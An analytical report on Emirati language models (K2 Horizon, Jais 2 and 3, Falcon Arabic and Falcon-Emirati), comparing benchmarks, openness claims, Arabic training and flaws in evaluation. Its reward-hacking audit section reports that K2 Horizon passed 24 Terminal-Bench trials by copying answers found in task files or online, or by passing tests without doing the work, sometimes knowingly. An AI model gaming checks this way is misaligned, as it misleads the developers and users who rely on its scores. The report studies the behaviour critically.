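IFM compared the flagship on 18 measures with four open-weight models from around the same time. The flagship came first on two and second on eight. It did best at agentic work, such as using software tools over many steps, and worst at expert-level science.

The comparison left out the most awkward rival. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model with open weights and about the same number of active parameters as the flagship, but it takes up less than a tenth of the memory. IFM listed it only beside its own 32B model. Setting the scores from IFM's separate comparisons side by side gives a less flattering picture:

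| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 65.3 | – | 59.9 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 48.0 | 34.6 | 28.7 | 37.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.2 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 33.9 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
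| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

The first three models have open weights and the last two are closed. Qwen3.8 27B, a Chinese model, beats the flagship on six of the nine measures for which IFM gives both scores. It is also cheaper to run, and would often be the better choice for an organisation that only wanted a capable model on its own machines.

The flagship, K2 Horizon, is unusually likely to decline a question rather than guess. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered 23 percent of the questions correctly, against 42.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It declined most of the others, while Luna nearly always guessed. The published rates imply that K2 Horizon gave wrong answers to about 19 percent of all the questions and Luna to about 53 percent. IFM trained K2 Horizon to decline in such cases, which makes it safer for looking up facts but less informative.

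The small models compare better with their rivals than the flagship does. The 7B solved 72.4 percent of a set of real software problems, compared with 50.8 percent for Qwen3.5 9B. MBZUAI calls the 7B the best model under 10 billion parameters. That holds for most of IFM's tests, but the 7B trailed the same Qwen model on graduate-level science, 75.6 to 80.6.

Contamination was the obvious worry after K2 Think. This time IFM searched its training data for test questions and removed 88,625 documents that matched its selected benchmarks. The search would miss reworded or translated questions.

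By late 2026 the flagship was some way behind the leaders. On launch day the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 47 on its intelligence index, 30 points more than its predecessor, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported. By 1 October Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 87.6 percent, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and testers had begun moving to a harder version. In November IFM published its own test, in which models look for mistakes in mathematics papers. Its flagship found 35.7 percent of the mistakes, placing eighth of 11 models and fourth of the six with open weights. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 percent, and GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 51.5 percent.

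### The reward-hacking audit

Terminal-Bench gives a model a live command line and a task, then runs a program to check the result. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole without demonstrating the skill the task was meant to measure, and the benchmark's makers score such attempts as zero.

IFM audited its own result. The flagship had tried each of 89 tasks eight times, which makes 712 trials, and it passed 500. IFM gave another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the full record of each pass along with the task and a reference solution, and asked whether the flagship had solved the task itself. The judge flagged 24 passes, spread over 10 tasks. Counting those as failures changes the score:

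- Before the audit: 500 ÷ 712 = 70.2 percent
- After the audit: (500 − 24) ÷ 712 = 66.9 percent

In 22 of the 24 cases, the model used an answer or solution it found in the task's files or online. In the other two, it passed the tests without doing the work. Some of its written reasoning identified what it had found as an answer or solution, so not all of these cases were accidental.

The lower figure is fairer to quote because it follows the benchmark's own rule. It would still put the flagship second among the five open-weight models, just ahead of MiniMax M3 at 65.2. But IFM didn't audit the other models, and their scores might fall too. The count also depends on the accuracy of a single AI judge.

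The flagship's score may also overstate how well the model would do in other software, because part of the gain came from familiarity with the terminal software used in the test. The model passed 37.8 percent of trials before its final training and 46.1 percent after reinforcement learning. The jump to 70.2 percent came with fine-tuning on demonstrations, some of them recorded in that same software. The model learned to wait for slow commands instead of interrupting them, which is useful anywhere. It also learned to write commands in the format the test's software accepts, and rejected responses fell from 3.26 per trial to 0.11.

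### What anyone could download, and when

MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release in history, with the data and code for every model. A Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune repeated the claim of full openness in its headline, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

IFM had so far only promised a full release of the larger models. The flagship's download page said that the final checkpoint was out and that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". The page for the 36B model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, carried the same notice, while IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* described the 7B's data and code as already public. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, an article on the German site KIberblick, judged the licence sound but noted that the promised training data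 was missing. At launch, the flagship was an open-weights model like Falcon, but with a more permissive licence.

IFM had largely kept its promise by November. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, logs from 58 training runs, 17 collections of code and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Three parts of the data are missing from that total:

- Datasets that IFM took from other publishers, such as Nvidia. Users have to get these from the source.
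- The multilingual text, about 7 percent of the pretraining mixture, including the Arabic collection made for Jais.
- The data for the later stages of training. IFM published the programs that generated it, so outsiders can make their own version.

The last of these is harder than it sounds because Kimi K3, one of the teachers, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a second run would produce different text. *Jais 3* slightly overstates K2 Horizon's openness by describing every part of it as public. The release still counts as fully open by the definition used here, which accepts a recipe in place of data, and it includes much more than TII published for Falcon.

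Few outsiders could afford to repeat the flagship's training anyway. The release is more useful for studying how models learn. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same text in the same order, as were the 7B and 32B models, so researchers can compare checkpoints within each pair to see what difference size or routing made.

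## Arabic models from both institutions, 2025–2026

K2 Horizon had already been trained on Arabic, the second-largest of the 17 languages in its multilingual pretraining text. IFM had also built the tokenizer from text that was roughly a quarter Arabic. *Jais 3* reports that MBZUAI and its partners still raised each model's average Arabic score by 9 to 35 points when they trained it further to make Jais 3.

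### Why Arabic is still hard for general models

Arabic speakers write formal documents in Modern Standard Arabic, but in everyday life they use regional dialects with their own words and grammar. *Jais 2* (2026) gives examples of "How are you?" as said to a man: *kayfa haluka* in the formal language, *izzayak* in Egypt, *shlonak* in the Gulf and *kif dayir* in Morocco. Many people also type their dialect in Latin letters, a practice called Arabizi. Ordinary Arabic writing leaves out most short vowels, so one spelling can stand for several words that readers must tell apart by context.

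Arabic text on the web is limited, and much of it is classical, religious or news writing, which gives a model few examples of how people talk.

On one multilingual exam, Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.7 points lower in Arabic than in English, Gemma 3 27B 7.8 points lower and Qwen3-32B 6.9 points lower. Those models are now old, and results for the newest ones are mixed. Jais 3's developers wrote 220 office tasks around Arabic documents, such as turning a list of film grants into a spreadsheet and a memo, and compared the results with those from a similar English set. Of 21 models that could do any of the tasks, 18 did worse in Arabic. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 30.5 percent in English and 4.5 percent in Arabic. The three exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models. Small differences mean little because the two sets contain different tasks. Still, some of the strongest general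 models no longer have an obvious Arabic gap in this kind of work.

### Training from scratch: Jais 2

MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras released Jais 2 in December 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic, about eight times what the first Jais had, plus 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. The Arabic covered 17 dialects as well as Arabizi. For fine-tuning, the team added material on subjects that developers of general-purpose models tend to neglect, including poetry, Islamic questions, cooking and the interpretation of dreams.

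Starting from scratch let the team design a vocabulary of 150,272 tokens around Arabic, so that Arabic words break into fewer pieces. It also required a lot of computing. If the 70B model was trained on all 2.2 trillion tokens once, its pretraining took about 9.2 × 10²³ operations, 30 times as many as the first Jais required. Jais 2 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, too few for a long report.

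### Memory for long texts: Falcon-H1 Arabic

The Falcon series had no Arabic-focused model until 2025, when TII adapted Falcon 3 7B to make Falcon Arabic. Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues explain in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* that they used only text originally written in Arabic, to capture the culture better. TII's *Falcon Arabic* gives the model's context limit as 32,000 tokens.

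Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026, in sizes of 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. The smallest accepts 128,000 tokens and the others 256,000, according to Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*. Inputs of that length are a problem for ordinary attention, because the model stores numbers for every token it has read so that later tokens can look back at them:

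memory = 2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

For Jais 2 70B, which has 68 layers and 56 heads of 128 numbers each, this comes to about 1.9 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. The total is 16 gigabytes at the model's limit of 8,192 tokens and would be about 500 gigabytes at 256,000 tokens.

Falcon-H1 Arabic combines attention with a state-space component called Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of a record of each token:

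hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the current token, hₜ is the summary after reading it, and yₜ is the output. A controls how much of the old summary to keep, B what to add from the new token, and C what to read out. The summary uses the same memory after ten tokens as after 200,000, but a fixed-size summary loses details, such as an exact figure from an early page. Falcon-H1 therefore runs both components side by side in every block and joins their outputs. Attention can still look up details, but it needs fewer heads, so memory grows more slowly as the text gets longer.

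A model can accept a long text without using it well. Jais 3's developers asked models 100 questions about sets of Arabic documents roughly 100,000 tokens long. The general-purpose Falcon-H1 34B, which has the same hybrid design as the Arabic version, answered 14 correctly, while Qwen3.8 27B answered 79. The test did not include the Arabic version, which TII fine-tuned for long documents. Also in January, TII released Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid model trained for step-by-step reasoning.

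Falcon-H1 Arabic looks more like an adaptation of Falcon-H1 than a model designed "from the ground up" for Arabic, which is how TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* describes it. Its developers trained it on only about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and multilingual text, and wrote of preserving Falcon-H1's existing abilities.

### Adapting K2 Horizon: Jais 3

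MBZUAI and its partners unveiled Jais 3 in October 2026. Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, covered the launch, and the technical paper followed in November. Each of its six models starts from the finished K2 Horizon model of the same size. The main stage is continual pretraining, or more practice at predicting text, on 201.5 billion tokens:

| Material | Share |
|---|---|
| Natural Arabic web text and literature | 19% |
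| Translated and synthetic Arabic, including Arabizi | 38% |
| English side of conversations paired with dialect translations | 6% |
| Arabic books supplied by partners | 6% |
| Arabic instructions, exam questions, English finance texts and other small sets | 6% |
| Replay of K2 Horizon's own training data | 25% |

Synthetic text makes up so much of the mixture because the developers ran out of natural Arabic long before they reached their target. They had a model render English web pages in Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan Arabizi. GLM-5, a Chinese model, and Jais 2 each translated English conversations into the dialects, and another model graded the results. Human checking was limited. People rated only 50 short samples of the translated reasoning texts, the largest of these sources.

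The natural text was hard to clean because rules designed for English discard good Arabic. One list of offensive words matched part of *zabun*, the word for "customer". The standard filter would have removed 38 percent of Arabic Wikipedia's articles, though only about 0.2 percent of the text in them was junk. The developers therefore wrote separate rules for almost every source.

Training on new text changes the same parameters that hold the model's English, reasoning and tool use, so the developers replayed old data to reduce forgetting. Jais 3 could have lost more than most adapted models because it started from a finished assistant. The developers tried making old data 10, 25 and 50 percent of the mixture, and 25 percent gave the best balance. They kept that share during fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instructions, grammar and vowel marking.

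By the usual rule, continual pretraining of the 375B model took about 2.9 × 10²² operations. That is 1.4 percent of what K2 Horizon's flagship needed, and about as much as the entire training of the first Jais.

### Where Jais 3 leads and where it trails

The table gives percentages on school and university exams (ArabicMMLU), cultural common sense (ArabCulture), recognising dialects (QADI) and the Arabic office tasks.

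| Model | ArabicMMLU | ArabCulture | QADI | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 3.7B | 83.3 | 84.3 | 68.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 75.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| Jais 3 7B | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 84.1 | 87.0 | 62.1 | 0.9 |
| Jais 3 32B | 88.6 | 88.2 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.5 | 91.4 | 70.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85.8 | 85.0 | 51.5 | 78.6 |
| Jais 2 70B | 80.7 | 82.1 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
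| Jais 3 375B | 89.3 | 89.8 | 71.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.3 | 89.8 | 60.5 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 60.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.6 | 95.7 | 74.3 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.9 | 93.8 | 70.4 | 96.4 |

Jais 3 has a large advantage among small models, but most of it is gone by 32 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose open-weight model, beats Jais 3 32B on six of seven dialect tests and most tests of cultural and religious knowledge. Qwen3.8 leads on office work. The 375B model roughly matches Claude Sonnet 5 but is well behind the other two closed models in knowledge.

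At the largest size, Arabic training lowered the score on the Arabic office tasks. K2 Horizon 375B scored 69.1 percent before the training, five points more than Jais 3, the adapted version. The developers suspect the cause was training on demonstrations by MiniMax-M3, which scores only 49.5 percent. Smaller models could still learn from those demonstrations and gained 15 to 38 points.

Jais 3 beats every closed model tested at following detailed instructions in Arabic, such as using exactly three Arabic commas. The 375B model scores 93.9 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Jais 3's developers built the benchmark and used the same checking programs to reward the model in training. They kept the test prompts out of the training data, so the result shows real skill at these kinds of constraint, but it probably overstates the model's skill with other kinds.

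### Why Arabic rankings mislead

One ArabicMMLU question lists 15 as the correct number of NATO members. The alliance now has 32, so an up-to-date model loses a point. Another question, translated from English, asks how many letters a child writes when copying the alphabet five times. The official answer is 130, which assumes 26 letters, but the Arabic alphabet has 28, so the answer should be 140.

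To find such errors, Jais 3's developers collected every question that at least one strong model had got wrong. They showed each question and its official answer to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and removed the question only if all three found a serious flaw. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3 percent. A medical benchmark lost the largest share, 18.2 percent, and Jais 3 375B's score on it rose by 13.7 points.

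Errors on that scale are much larger than many of the score differences that decide rankings. Jais 3 375B leads its size class on ArabicMMLU by 0.03 points, and the audit removed 5.3 percent of that test's questions. The audit can also bias the results, because two of its three judges are among the ranked models, and removing questions on which they reject the official answer is likely to help them. Flawed questions that every strong model "passed" remained in the test. Arabic speakers reviewed only a sample of the removed questions.

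The scoring method also matters. Older Arabic leaderboards score models by the probabilities they assign to possible answers, as the first Jais team did, which suits models that answer immediately. The Jais 3 team let models reason and write freely, then had another model grade the answer. The Jais 2 and Falcon-H1 Arabic teams both claimed leading results on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, which uses the older method, so those scores cannot be compared with Jais 3's. The Jais 3 team also compared its model with the general-purpose Falcon-H1 but not with Falcon-H1 Arabic. The two institutions' best Arabic models have still not been compared fairly.

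### Falcon-Emirati and a home-made benchmark

In October 2026 TII released Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1 Arabic for the dialect and culture of the UAE. It scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati speech, figures of speech, heritage and poetry. That was the best result among the open models TII tried, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

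TII also made the test. The same eight people wrote Alyah and introduced Falcon-H1 Arabic, and at least three of them co-wrote TII's post on the new model, Alsuwaidi and colleagues' *Falcon-Emirati* (2026). A local team is well placed to write such a test, but it also knows what the test rewards. In the Jais 3 comparisons, which used a slightly trimmed Alyah and a different scoring method, Gemma 4 31B scored 88.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.1. Falcon-Emirati is probably strong for its size, since Gemma 4 12B scored 82.5.

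The announcement offered Falcon-Emirati through TII's Falcon Chat service and did not mention downloadable weights. Without them, outsiders could not easily check the score.

### Factual answers and refusals

Like K2 Horizon, Jais 3 often declines to answer rather than give a wrong answer. In a test of 1,000 short factual questions, the 375B model declined to answer 77 percent of the questions it didn't get right in Arabic, and 94 percent in English. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was about 1 percent.

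Those rates make Jais 3 look more reliable than it is. The test's main score is F = 2c ÷ (1 + c + w), where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and w the share answered wrongly. Combining it with the rates above gives the full breakdown:

| Model and language | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 375B, Arabic | 5% | 22% | 73% |
| Jais 3 375B, English | 3% | 6% | 91% |
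| GPT-5.6 Sol, Arabic | 72% | 27% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, English | 72% | 28% | under 1% |

In Arabic, Jais 3 gives nearly as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol and far fewer right ones. When Jais 3 answers, it is right about one time in five. Its tendency to decline to answer also depends on letting it think at length. At the low-effort setting, every size of Jais 3 declined in fewer than 3 percent of such cases.

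On safety, the makers of Jais 2 worked on the training data, the fine-tuning examples and the instructions given to the model with each prompt. Jais 2 still refused harmful requests less often than its successor, especially in English. The Arabic test uses 1,254 harmful requests by native speakers, in the formal language and several dialects:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, Arabic | Harmful requests refused, English |
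|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 88.1% | 71.0% |
| Jais 3 32B | 93.1% | 97.5% |
| Jais 3 375B | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95.8% | 98.3% |

A model can score well on such tests by refusing harmless questions too. Jais 3 passed an English check for this, correctly handling 88 to 94 percent of a mix of harmless and harmful questions. Its developers ran no equivalent check in Arabic.

They also tested political questions on topics such as repression, human rights and disputed history. Graders judged each answer once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. Five of the six Jais 3 models scored above 98 percent on both. But an answer that refuses to take a position counts as safe from either side, just as a balanced account does. A model that avoided every question about political repression would get full marks, so the test cannot show whether a state-backed model steers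 users away from such subjects.

### What Jais 3 releases

The developers published the final weights of all six models and checkpoints from every stage of training, under the Apache 2.0 licence. They also released the training code, logs and settings, the evaluation code, the cleaned benchmarks and a record of every question they removed. They published only a sample of the training data, with recipes for the rest. The office tasks are not yet public.

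This release barely counts as fully open, because it provides recipes in place of most of the data. An outsider can follow the recipe for translating K2 Horizon's data but would get different translations. Nobody can reconstruct the books supplied by partners from a description. Jais 2, by comparison, was released as open weights.

### Does Arabic need its own models?

TII argues that big AI systems treat Arabic as an addition to models trained in English. Jais 3 was made that way, and its 7B version scores 85.2 on ArabicMMLU, compared with 80.7 for Jais 2 70B, which was trained from scratch for Arabic. Part of the difference comes from Jais 3's ability to reason before answering. Jais 2 70B still scores slightly higher than the largest Jais 3 on Arabic poetry, where broad training on Arabic text may matter more, but that is a narrow reason to pay for training another model from scratch.

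The view that general models will suffice is convincing for large models. An Arabic-speaking business that can run a 30-billion-parameter model has little reason to choose Jais 3 over Gemma for knowledge or over Qwen for office work, and Gemma and Qwen are likely to improve without any Emirati effort.

It is much less convincing for small models, which have less capacity for languages their developers don't prioritise. The smallest Jais 3, with 0.9 billion parameters, recognised dialects correctly 65.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for its best rival. It was also clearly better at translating between English, formal Arabic and the dialects. A model of that size can run on a phone, so people can use it in their own dialect without sending their words to a data centre.

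Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council above TII, makes a different argument in Al Bayan, that having these abilities at home leaves the UAE free to set its own priorities. Google has little commercial reason to perfect Emirati Arabic, but the weights of its Gemma models are open, so the UAE could also adapt those. To do that, it needs the Arabic data, the tests and people who know how to use them. With these, it can repeat the work whenever a better base model appears, from Abu Dhabi or elsewhere, at around 1 percent of the cost of a new flagship.
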